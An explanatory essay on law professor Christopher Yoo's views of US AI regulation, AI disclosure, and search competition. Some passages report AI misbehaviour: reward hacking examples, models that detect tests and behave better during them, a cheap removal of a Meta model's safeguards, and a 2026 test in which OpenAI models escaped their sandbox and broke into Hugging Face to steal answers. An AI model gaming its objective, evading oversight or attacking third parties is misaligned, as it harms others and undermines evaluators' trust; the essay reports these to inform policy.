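# Christopher S. Yoo on how to regulate artificial intelligence

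## How Yoo describes the American approach to AI regulation

Christopher S. Yoo is an American law professor who writes about the regulation of technology. He holds the Imasogie chair in law and technology at the University of Pennsylvania and is founding director of its Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition. He came to artificial intelligence from internet, telecommunications and competition law. The Silicon Flatirons profile *Christopher Yoo* lists "implementable AI standards" among his research projects. He also advises the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model legal principles, on its project on civil liability for AI. The International Center for Law & Economics profile *Christopher S. Yoo* lists him as an academic affiliate. The latter center promotes the economic analysis of law, and its policy positions are not necessarily Yoo's.

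Yoo surveyed American AI policy in 2020 with Alicia Lai, then a Penn law student, and again in 2024 with Alexander Mueller. Both surveys appeared in the *Journal of Law & Economic Regulation*, a Korean journal, and mostly report what governments did. They use a handful of distinctions that regulators apply in every field. Software that reads medical scans for signs of cancer illustrates these distinctions.

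| Term | Meaning | The scan-reading tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante rule | A requirement that a developer must meet before releasing a product or beginning a practice | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear the tool before hospitals can buy it |
| Ex post enforcement | Action after a product is in use, once someone can observe harm or a breach | A patient sues over a missed tumor |
| Soft law | Guidance, standards and voluntary commitments that no court enforces directly | The developer chooses to follow a published testing standard |
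| Sector-specific oversight | Regulation of AI by the agency already responsible for a field | The FDA handles the tool, and the Department of Transportation handles driverless cars |
| Horizontal regulation | One set of rules for AI in all fields | The tool and the car fall under one statute, as in the EU's AI Act |

The timing of regulation is a separate choice from its scope. The FDA regulates particular sectors and does much of its work ex ante, while a court hearing a negligence claim acts ex post under principles that cover every industry. Someone who opposes a general AI law may still want medical AI to go through strict approval before release.

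### The 2020 survey

Yoo and Lai (2020), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Tools in the United States*, give a "descriptive account" of about five years of policy. They find that the country relies on soft standards and certifications, with piecemeal measures at every level of government.

The highest-level document in the American approach is the executive order on AI leadership that President Trump signed in February 2019. Trump told federal agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, open more government data and models to outside researchers, and support training for an AI workforce. Yoo and Lai note that the training goals came with no additional money. Two of the order's instructions mattered most for regulation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rulemaking, had to advise agencies on how to regulate AI, and the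 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to plan technical standards.

OMB published its draft guidance in January 2020. It gave agencies ten principles to consider: public trust, public participation, scientific integrity, risk assessment, benefits and costs, flexibility, fairness, disclosure, safety and security, and coordination between agencies. Yoo and Lai report that OMB also warned against a "precautionary approach" that would hold AI to "an impossibly high standard" and so deprive society of its benefits. In OMB's view, agencies did not have to write rules and could instead issue guidance for their sector, run pilot programs with waivers, or rely on voluntary standards. Where a national standard was essential, OMB said, agencies could use their authority against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" state laws. Stronger complaints about such laws followed five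 years later.

NIST's August 2019 plan identified nine areas that needed standards, including terminology and risk management, and largely left each agency to adapt the standards to its own field. It singled out the FDA and the Department of Transportation as ahead of other agencies.

The FDA had recognized that its traditional device rules did not suit software that keeps learning after approval. In 2019 it proposed to sort such software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to the medical decision. Yoo and Lai describe two routes to market for software that supports clinical decisions. A program for a non-serious condition, or one whose reasoning a doctor can check independently, would take the more permissive 510(k) route, in which a developer shows that a device is equivalent to one already on sale. A program for critical situations, or one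 that relies on machine learning, would take the more restrictive "de novo" route. They judge that the scheme encourages innovation in low-risk software but that its effect on higher-risk software is "much less clear".

The Department of Transportation took a softer approach to automated vehicles. It issued ten voluntary principles, and its road-safety agency opened a public website for data from road tests. Fourteen states had joined, along with companies including GM, Toyota and Waymo, but joining was voluntary and each participant chose how much data to submit. These vehicle initiatives were close to pure soft law, whereas sector-specific oversight in medicine included the power to keep products off the market.

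Congress had proposed far more AI legislation than it had passed. Under two companion bills, the government would have spent $1.6 billion over ten years (the House version) or $2.2 billion over five (the Senate version) on AI research. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required companies to assess high-risk automated systems for accuracy, bias, privacy and security, and to fix the flawed ones. A consumer privacy bill would have required similar assessments for algorithms that decide who gets housing, education, a job or credit. The enacted measures Yoo and Lai mention are two more modest provisions in a defense act, which called for a report on the Pentagon's AI strategy and a policy on digital engineering skills in the armed forces.

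States and cities had often adopted stricter rules than the federal government. San Francisco banned its police and other city bodies from using facial recognition. Maryland required employers to get an applicant's consent before using it in a job interview, and Illinois required employers who assess video interviews with AI to disclose this in writing, explain how the system works and obtain consent. Florida, by contrast, allowed fully automated vehicles on public roads.

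Yoo and Lai come closest to taking a side in their conclusion. They predict that US policy will probably weigh the benefits of innovation far above the costs, because algorithmic tools often outperform people on accuracy, consistency and speed, and "an overly precautionary approach would deprive society of those advancements". This time they do not attribute the thought to OMB. The more natural reading is that they share this view, though the sentence could be only an account of how policymakers reason, since it explains a prediction. Sharing the view commits them to little, because hardly anyone defends excessive precaution and they do not identify a requirement that would count as excessive.

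### The Biden years

The second survey, *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Regulation During the Biden Administration* (Yoo and Mueller, 2024), finds that the federal government had a "much greater willingness" to address risks of harm proactively but still preferred voluntary self-regulation and sector-specific oversight. Yoo and Mueller examine President Biden's executive order on AI, which they call a landmark; NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI; the actions of individual agencies; and a "flurry" of legislative activity in the states.

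In 2020 Yoo and Lai found it difficult to discern explicit trends in federal regulation. Four years later Yoo and Mueller wrote that "a clear governance framework has taken shape". The difference is partly due to changes in soft law, because NIST had moved from a plan for standards to a framework that organizations could use. But Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in those four years, and the administration worked mainly through powers that agencies already held, as the American Action Forum's *Primer* recounts.

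The two surveys suggest that Yoo has some sympathy for a light touch, but they are not enough evidence to say he recommends it. In the second survey, Yoo and Mueller contrast the American preference with "heavy handed interventions", which is not a neutral phrase, and they credit the administration with a deliberate effort to balance public safety against innovation and competitiveness. They do not conclude that it struck the right balance, and others thought it had not. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that the Biden order stretched executive authority well beyond its statutory limits and turned a 1950s law for encouraging production into a tool for restricting some kinds of AI. The Regulatory Review's *Biden's Artificial Intelligence Legacy* (2024) recorded another worry, a "regulatory crossfire" in which several agencies claim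 authority over the same conduct.

### What became of the framework

The second survey is dated November 30, 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order, as the International Center for Law & Economics noted in *ICLE Comments to OSTP on Development of an AI Action Plan*. Congress had enacted nothing comparable. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2025 report by the Congressional Research Service, found that no federal law established broad authority over the development or use of AI, and that the executive branch's focus appeared to be moving from safety toward security. Yoo and Mueller's caveat that questions remained about the long-term trajectory has held up better than their use of the word "clear".

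Meanwhile, state legislatures considered more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025, the House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of the budget bill, but Congress later removed it. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* describes a last-minute attempt in November to attach a similar provision to the annual defense bill.

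On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order that authorized the Attorney General to sue states over AI laws and tied some federal funding to what states enact, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). It also directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal policy that would override state laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order cited the "patchwork" of state rules as one of its grounds, a complaint OMB had made in 2020. Another law firm, DWT (2025), thought states were certain to challenge any concrete step. Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham law professor and the guest in Hendrix's *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), had already predicted that the order would fail in court. Lawmakers were still seeking a statute in June 2026, when two House members, one from each party, released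 a draft bill. It would bar states for three years from targeting the development of AI models and require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

American policy departed most sharply from the approach Yoo's surveys describe in 2026. After Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had strong hacking abilities, Trump signed an order on June 2 that called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to the most advanced models. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available sibling. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice the public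 lost access to both models until July 1. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had asked it to do so.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime that is "voluntary" in name only. No statute requires a license, but a company that refuses a request now has reason to fear export controls. OpenAI did not give that fear as its motive, so this part of the case is inferred from the timing. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the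 legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) repeated the charge of de facto licensing and observed that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covers. Both pieces are one critic's view, but the intelligence firm Stratfor drew a similar conclusion in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), though it worried more about lost sales to Chinese rivals than about abuse of power.

So the 2024 finding holds in part. State lawmaking and the agencies' statutory powers outlasted the change of president because both came from legislatures. The executive order that coordinated the approach depended on one president's signature and has been replaced. The new order applies before a model is released, covers the model regardless of the field in which it is used, and relies on criteria that the public cannot read. None of these features fits a preference for voluntary measures and sector-specific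 oversight. By late June, some in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

### Can sector agencies cover the risks?

Legal scholars were debating whether to regulate AI as a technology well before the government tried it. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that rules for particular applications will always miss something. They thank Yoo in their acknowledgments, though this doesn't show that he agrees. Some risks, they say, exist wherever AI operates. For example, a system that can infer personal details from metadata threatens privacy in a bank as much as in a hospital. Developers of general-purpose models also cannot guarantee that people will use them as intended. In one experiment, researchers spent roughly $200 to strip the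 safeguards from a Meta language model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model then answered a request for the 1918 influenza virus that it had earlier refused, and it is unclear which sector agency should have prevented this.

Arbel and colleagues would therefore have government oversee design, training and testing as well as use, and require firms to get a license before developing a new system or applying one in a new context. They consider ex post enforcement inadequate because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a wrongdoer, and penalties may come late or deter too little. Under deep uncertainty, they favor a "maximin" rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which is nearly the opposite of what OMB advised in 2020.

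One of their examples is a coding error at OpenAI that flipped the sign of the reward in a training run, so the model learned to produce the text that human raters had scored lowest. Serious mistakes can evidently happen long before a product reaches the FDA. But the developers found this one themselves when the run ended, and the example does not show that licensing would have caught it sooner.

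A good reply in defense of sector-specific oversight, though not Yoo's own, is that much of the harm AI does depends on where people use it. An image classifier that mislabels holiday photographs is a nuisance, but the same error rate in a cancer clinic can kill. The FDA knows how to weigh the tumors a tool misses against those that radiologists miss, and a general AI regulator would have to rebuild that expertise for medicine, aviation and lending. In a paper on rationales for regulating AI, the National AI Advisory Committee called matching interventions to harms "a mainstay of regulatory analysis" (NAIAC 2023, citing Stephen Breyer). Delay can also harm people if the tool is better than the human it would assist, and a defender could use Yoo and Lai's remark about the human baseline to make this point.

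Sector agencies also act under statutes, through published rules that courts can review. By contrast, Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, faults the June 2026 order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Heath's criticism applies more to improvised licensing than to licensing itself. Conner wants Congress to write a framework with judicial review. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, views the same order as the basis for a workable regime, but one with the defect that nobody has to comply.

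Existing oversight does not always fit AI well. The International Center for Law & Economics complains that the FDA's premarket process, built for static physical devices, conflicts with diagnostic algorithms that learn continuously. Regulators could fix that within the sector, but they cannot resolve the disagreement over how much precaution is worthwhile there, and history does not resolve it either. Arbel and colleagues point to nuclear reactors as a beneficial technology that society rightly refuses to let just anyone operate. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay that argues for going beyond existing law and soft law, acknowledges the rival lesson that overregulation of nuclear power arguably deprived the world of abundant clean energy.

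The reply is weakest on the kind of case that prompted the government to act in 2026. Mythos could get into computer systems before any hospital, bank or carmaker had started using it, and that ability is not specific to any one sector. A defender can admit this gap and still keep most of the position by accepting a narrow statute for the most capable models and letting the agencies that know each field regulate how they are used. Arbel and colleagues leave room for this division, since they accept that issue-specific rules "will often be appropriate" and do not rate the likelihood of a large-scale AI calamity as high.

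## What Yoo thinks AI developers should disclose

Between the two surveys, Yoo published a short law review essay with a recommendation of his own. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, Yoo (2024) argues that a meaningful transparency regime has to cover the algorithm, the data it learned from, the tests it went through before release, and its behavior afterwards. He does not say whether Congress should impose a disclosure standard, which agency would run it, or whether a voluntary standard would be enough.

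Yoo criticizes an idea associated with the law professor Frank Pasquale, that the key first step is to make algorithms transparent and intelligible. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), Pasquale warned about algorithms that affect people's lives while their workings stay hidden. Many governments have since endorsed the goal. Yoo cites the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, NIST's risk framework and the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, among others, and complains that such statements are too general to act on.

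A made-up example helps show what each layer adds. Suppose a company uses software to score and rank applicants for engineering jobs. The software learned from ten years of the company's own hiring decisions.

### What the code leaves out

The most basic kind of transparency is algorithmic disclosure, in which a developer reveals a system's code, or the variables it uses and the weight it gives each. For the hiring software, the developer might list degrees, years of experience and gaps in employment, with a number beside each. A regulator could then easily see whether the list included sex or race. Yoo accepts that this is useful but gives several reasons why it reveals too little.

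Some algorithms are too complex for an observer to follow. A large language model has billions of weights, and none of them has a label like "experience".

Even a short, readable list can mislead, because an algorithm can reproduce a forbidden criterion through permitted variables that correlate with it. Lawyers call this proxy discrimination. For example, women take more career breaks to care for children, so software that penalizes gaps in employment will lower women's scores without using sex as a variable. Yoo points to research that found proxy discrimination in health care, education and employment.

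A regulator could also mistake a correction for discrimination. If past recruiters undervalued women, the developer may have to include sex in the model to correct for it. Checking for forbidden variables therefore can't establish whether a model discriminates. Yoo takes much of this argument from Anupam Chander's review of Pasquale's book, and his own contribution is more in the other three layers.

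Disclosure also faces a legal obstacle, because code can be a trade secret. Yoo cites *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that the government can owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company has given it. He suggests that the government might therefore have to pay an algorithm's owner each time it hands over the algorithm in response to a subpoena. The case is less of a barrier to a general disclosure rule than this suggests, because the Court found a possible taking only where the government had promised Monsanto confidentiality, and none where Monsanto had submitted data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A rule that specified in advance what developers must reveal would therefore be less likely to require compensation. Pasquale had also anticipated the problem and asked only for a "qualified" transparency that respects intellectual property.

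### Training data

An AI model finds patterns in its training data and applies them to new cases, so its results depend on that data. Yoo wants developers to disclose the data's source, scope, quality and internal correlations. For the hiring software, the source is the company's own records, and the scope is the years, offices and jobs they cover. Quality includes whether entries are missing or wrong. The correlations would show how closely employment gaps track sex, which a regulator needs to know to recognize those gaps as a proxy for sex in the list of variables.

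Bias is the best-known reason to look at the data. Amazon dropped an AI recruiting tool after it reproduced the preference for men in the company's earlier hiring. Yoo spends more time on the data's scope, and his main example is weather forecasting. Conventional forecasts solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, which can take hours. AI models rely on statistical patterns in past weather. Early studies found them 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and more accurate, including on the paths of tropical cyclones and on extreme heat and cold. But rarer kinds of extreme weather hardly appear in the records, and researchers worried that the models would miss them. When Yoo was writing, even the models' proponents regarded them as a complement to conventional forecasting.

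Yoo argues that adding more data of the same kind, as engineers often do when a model is weak, won't widen the range of situations the model can handle. Another ten years of the company's records wouldn't help the hiring software assess kinds of applicants the company has never hired.

Even data with the right scope can go out of date. Zillow, the property website, lost billions of dollars on a business that used an algorithm to price and buy homes, and some observers blame the pandemic, which made the housing market behave in ways it had not before. Zillow's investors would have learned from disclosure which years the data came from, but not that a pandemic was coming.

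Disclosing training data also has practical limits. A large model's training set is too big to review without software, and copyright, privacy and computer-access laws restrict what developers may collect or reveal. A description of the data doesn't show what the model does with it, so Yoo turns to testing.

### Testing before release

Yoo wants developers to disclose how they tested a system as well as whether it passed. For example, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, has a standard for automated vehicles that combines several testing methods, including simulation, closed courses and public roads. The standard concentrates on seven driving scenarios that its drafters considered the most important. A buyer who knows only that a car meets the standard can't tell whether those scenarios include, say, a child running out from behind a parked van.

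A test can also miss important variations within the situation it covers. Yoo describes seat belts that passed a crash test but failed when engineers moved the test weight, which changed the angle of the stress on the belts' floor anchors. If passengers sit in ways that produce the second angle, passing the original test was weak evidence that the belts were safe.

In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, a system meets its stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. Sometimes the designers choose a poor objective. Designers of a pancake-flipping robot rewarded it for the time the pancake stayed off the floor, expecting a series of neat flips, but the robot flung the pancake as high as it could. In other cases the objective is reasonable but the designers forget to restrict the means, as when a program that was supposed to play Tetris for as long as possible paused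 the game.

Suppose the developer of the hiring software reports that it agreed with human recruiters in 90% of past cases. Someone who knows how the test worked will see that it measured agreement with the recruiters, including their prejudices, rather than how well the chosen applicants did the job. Software that learned to favor graduates of the recruiters' old universities might score very well on this test. An outsider who knows the method can give the result less weight, but still can't tell how the software will perform in an office the test didn't cover.

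### Evaluation after release

In his conclusion, Yoo marks the last layer as the most important. Complex systems show emergent behavior, which no one can predict by examining the parts. Yoo infers that any AI standard must include some auditing and testing after release. This is the closest the essay comes to a position on the timing of regulation. He thinks disclosure before release is necessary but can't reveal every problem.

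Yoo's clearest example is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, which he says began when a trader's error set off a cascade of automated trades. Market indices fell 9 to 10% in four and a half minutes and recovered over the next fifteen, while some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Each program was following its own rules, and a regulator who had read each one separately would not have predicted the crash.

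Hostile users can also cause surprises. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from what people wrote to it on Twitter. Once trolls noticed, they took sixteen hours to get it to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Yoo also counts hallucinations among these surprises. These are false statements that language models produce in fluent prose, and he cites a conversation in which ChatGPT got his early career wrong.

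Developers can find some of these problems before release. They can run hiring software on trial applications and compare men's scores with women's before any employer buys it, and they can check a chatbot's answers against known facts. Yoo is right that finding proxy discrimination usually means looking at outputs, but tests like these produce outputs before release. His argument is stronger for the flash crash and Tay, where the trouble came from other people and programs that laboratory tests would not have included.

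The best evidence for it is a study of job advertisements. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran the same Facebook ad in 191 countries, aimed it at men and women aged 18 and over, and initially bid at most 20 cents a click. The ad reached over 20% more men than women. Facebook displayed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2 million times to women, and the gap was widest among people in their prime career years.

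Lambrecht and Tucker then tested possible reasons why fewer women were shown the ad. Facebook's algorithm had probably not learned that women ignore such ads, because women who saw this one clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of the time, against 0.131%). It had probably not picked up local prejudice either, because the gap was no larger in countries where women had less education or were less likely to work. Women also didn't use Facebook less than men. The remaining explanation was price. Advertisers compete in an auction for each person's attention, and Facebook's suggested bids were higher for women, especially young women, so an algorithm that looks for the cheapest clicks will show more ads to men. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker explains that women cost more to reach because they make more of a household's purchasing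 decisions, and says the same would apply to ads for housing, insurance or jobs in banking.

Yoo calls the study a field experiment, but Lambrecht and Tucker avoid that term because they did not randomize who saw the ad. They also could not observe Facebook's auction directly, so their price explanation rests on suggested bids and on ruling out other explanations. It is still persuasive, partly because men also saw more of the ads when Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar campaigns on three other platforms. Like Yoo, they conclude that a regulator who read the algorithm would probably have found instructions to minimize advertisers' costs and nothing about women.

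The study also illustrates Yoo's point that some corrections require using the forbidden variable, in this case sex. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to even out the numbers by running separate campaigns for men and women, but Facebook rejected the ads because federal law does not allow employment ads aimed at one sex.

The hiring software's results depend partly on systems its developer does not control. Even if it scored men and women equally well, the company could still interview mostly men because an advertising algorithm had shown the job mostly to men. Only a record of who applies, who gets an interview and who gets hired would reveal this. Yoo doesn't say who should keep such a record, how often anyone should check it, or what result should count as a failure. He considers testing after release the most important layer but develops it least, writing that its details "largely remain to be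 defined" and leaving them to future work.

### Does disclosure help people cheat?

Yoo thinks this openness also makes systems easier to game. Website owners study how search engines rank pages and adjust their own pages to rank higher, often without making them more useful. Disclosing more about the rankings makes this easier. He connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. For example, an applicant who knew that hiring software gave higher scores for the phrase "project leadership" would repeat it throughout the application.

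Yoo discusses people gaming AI systems together with specification gaming, in which a system exploits its own objective, but publicity affects the two differently. Search optimizers and job applicants need information about how a system works to game it. The pancake robot did not need published information to exploit its objective, so secrecy would not have stopped it. Yoo notes the tension between transparency and testing but does not resolve it.

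The law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued in 2026 that companies and agencies raise the danger of gaming more often than it deserves, because secrecy also protects them from scrutiny. A company that has spent too little on accuracy, or whose software is biased, can hardly give that as its reason for keeping the software secret, but it can say that disclosure would help people cheat.

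They argue that disclosure leads to serious gaming only if the software relies on a trait that is an imperfect stand-in for what the employer wants to know, applicants can change that trait with little effort or expense, and the change raises their score without making them better suited to the job. Padding a résumé with invented experience meets all three conditions. Taking a course in software that the job requires fails the last one, since the employer gets a better applicant. Removing hints of one's sex from an application doesn't meet all three either if the algorithm wrongly marks women down, because that corrects an error.

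They propose that companies first disclose information that nobody can exploit. A company would report how its decisions are distributed across groups and how often it wrongly accepts or rejects members of each. A company with an overall error rate of 10%, for example, might have a rate of 3% for most applicants and 35% for a minority, and knowing this would not help an applicant cheat. If the figures looked suspicious, the company would have to justify them or disclose more, perhaps only to an auditor.

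This answers much of Yoo's worry and supplies some of the content missing from his fourth layer. It works less well in hiring, because an employer rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the share of each group that gets an interview is visible anyway, and that regulators have reason to look more closely at a company that can't estimate its errors. Their argument about motives is based on incentives, so it justifies checking a company's claim about gaming but doesn't show that the claim is false.

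### How the essay fits current systems

Yoo reasoned that because GPT-4's training data originally ended in September 2021, its answers about later events "must inevitably be hallucinations". That no longer holds for models that can search the web and summarize recent news. The cutoff date is still worth disclosing, but users now also need to know whether a model searches the web and which sources it uses.

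Yoo also says that AI algorithms are "constantly learning", which he thinks makes continued evaluation more urgent. Tay did learn this way, but many language models do not, because the developer fixes their weights at release and conversations with users don't change them. Evaluation after release is still necessary because developers replace models with new versions and connect them to new tools, and users find uses that nobody tested.

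A more serious problem with testing before release is that some recent models can detect a test and may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Yoo's example of seat belts that failed because the test was too narrow doesn't capture this problem. A closer comparison is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they ran. If a model does this, even a full description of the test method would be falsely reassuring unless the developer also reported how often the model seemed to detect the test.

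An incident in July 2026 exposed a gap between two of the layers. OpenAI (2026) was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using a problem set called ExploitGym, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in software that fetched code packages. They then targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of the answers. They broke into its systems with stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the solutions from its database. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack but did not know at first whose model was responsible.

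This was specification gaming, as with the pancake robot, but here it harmed another company. In its later technical report, OpenAI describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the problems, and says reward hacking is common in training and evaluation.

Yoo's framework would not have revealed the incident. In its third layer, developers tell a product's users how they tested it, and the fourth layer begins once the product is in use. Of the two models involved, the one that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it would have had no users to inform. Trusted partners had received the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, but the harm came from an internal test with safeguards reduced, so evaluating how the partners used the model would not have revealed it.

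The public learned of the attack because both companies chose to disclose it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in Fortune (2026) that no current policy on frontier models would have required them to tell even the government. But laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", and LawAI finds it far from clear whether the attack qualified.

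Yoo's framework leaves the gap open, but his reasoning about emergent behavior supports closing it. If nobody can predict what a complex system will do, it can behave unexpectedly as soon as a developer runs it. OpenAI's technical report records that agents had already misused the same package software in May and early July. A duty to report serious incidents during testing, whether or not the developer plans to release the model, would cover cases like this one.

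## How Yoo applies competition and copyright law to AI

Competition and copyright law already apply to AI companies, unlike the standard Yoo discusses in his disclosure essay, which nobody has written yet. He has written about how courts should apply both bodies of law. Yoo (2024), in *Generative AI’s Potential Impact on Online Competition*, considers whether generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, could weaken Google's dominance of internet search. In an article posted in October 2026, he discusses when copyright law should count sales that authors lose to AI against the developer.

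### The search case and the value of data

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020 for monopolizing search. One of their main theories was that search data creates a feedback loop. A search engine records what people type and which results they click. If most people who search for "jaguar" click on the car and not the cat, the engine can move the car up. More users produce more of this data, the data improves the results, and better results attract more users. Google also paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine on their devices. The government argued that this kept rivals from getting enough users to improve their own results in the same way.

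Yoo says the importance of scale is "a matter of some dispute" and cites three pieces of evidence that it matters less than the government thought. One is a remark by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that the company typically runs its analyses on random samples of 0.1% of its data. This is weak evidence, because a thousandth of Google's data is still a great deal, and a sample that shows whether a change improves results on average may contain nothing about a rare query. The government answered that small search engines suffer most on rare queries. The trial court accepted an analysis of 3.7 million distinct queries in which 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Microsoft's Bing.

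Yoo also cites an experiment by one of Google's expert witnesses, who found that each extra batch of user data improves results less than the one before. The expert attributed only 3% of the difference in quality between Google and Bing to Google's scale. Government lawyers contested the findings on cross-examination. Even if the estimate is right, it compares Google with Bing, which already has a lot of data. If returns diminish, a new company lacks the early batches that improve results most.

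The third piece of evidence comes from Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google employee who co-founded the rival search engine Neeva. Yoo writes that Ramaswamy conceded Neeva could profitably deliver high-quality results with a market share of only 2.5%. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023) mostly supports this. Ramaswamy agreed that Neeva could compete with Google at roughly that scale, but he called the number "exceptionally specific" and said it was a rough target. The target was about 20 million subscribers out of some 800 million people in the United States and western Europe. He also estimated that Neeva could sustain itself on $200 million to $300 million a year, which would take only four to six million subscribers at $50 each.

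The testimony suggests that a good search engine can survive with a small audience, but Neeva never found even that, and it closed its consumer search engine in 2023. It had asked Apple to list it among the search engines in the Safari browser, where Ramaswamy testified it had no visibility. The 2.5% figure therefore only partly answers the government's theory about data, and it doesn't address the government's complaint about access to users.

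Yoo is more interested in whether generative AI will make the dispute about data obsolete. In 2023 Microsoft rebuilt Bing around OpenAI's GPT-4, which was trained mainly on material that is in principle available to anyone. If a model like this can supply good answers, a rival may not need Google's long record of clicks. Neeva's experience partly supports this idea. Ramaswamy testified that the company had seen language processing as a possible "short circuit" to better rankings, and that many of its techniques worked. But Neeva also paid several million dollars a year to license anonymous data to get its models started.

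Yoo points out that Microsoft and Google both had to "walk a tightrope" on this question. Microsoft told investors that AI made Bing a stronger rival, but its witnesses testified that a search engine still needed user data. Google quoted Microsoft's announcements to play down its own advantage, while the Justice Department accused Google of holding back an AI search product to protect its monopoly. Early studies suggested that Bing's traffic was growing faster than Google's, but later reports found that market shares had barely changed in the second half of 2023.

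Yoo concludes that courts must allow for business models unlike those of the past and make "predictive judgments" about how competition will develop. He thinks they should spend less effort on "hot documents" in which executives talk of crushing their rivals, and more on whether the market has the structural features that a theory of harm requires. In search, a court would ask whether a newcomer can get data and users from somewhere other than Google. Yoo also wants evidence of effects on consumers, since a court that looks only at rivals' losses may protect competitors rather than competition. He doesn't say which side should have won, and he accepts that AI could strengthen incumbents.

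### What the court decided

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. He was not persuaded by the evidence that scale matters little, and found that Google's default contracts had denied rivals the scale they needed to compete. He thought AI might transform search one day but found that it "has not supplanted the traditional ingredients that define general search".

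The court focused mainly on the past in this ruling, but it was deciding a question about past conduct. Google's liability depended on contracts it had used for over a decade, and a new technology could not make them lawful in retrospect. Yoo's advice about forecasting matters more when a judge chooses a remedy, because the remedy has to work in the future market.

In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case" by the remedies stage. No witness at the 2023 trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing treated it as central. Mehta was less comfortable with prediction than Yoo, comparing it to gazing into a crystal ball, which he called "[n]ot exactly a judge's forte".

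The evidence he collected was mixed on whether AI was hurting Google's search business. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were using chatbots. But chatbots had not replaced search engines, and AI may have been helping Google. Its US queries rose by 1.5 to 2% after it introduced AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Mehta found the market for generative AI "highly competitive", with plenty of capital and new entrants such as Grok and DeepSeek quickly catching up.

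Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He let Google keep paying for default placement because banning the payments would have hurt the companies that receive them. But he ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors and barred exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini chatbot. The judgment lasts six years.

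Mehta included Gemini to keep Google's dominance from spreading into a market he had just found competitive. This is the kind of predictive judgment Yoo asks for, but it led to more intervention, which shows that forecasting does not always favor restraint. The order to share data also gives rivals directly what Yoo hoped they might get from public sources.

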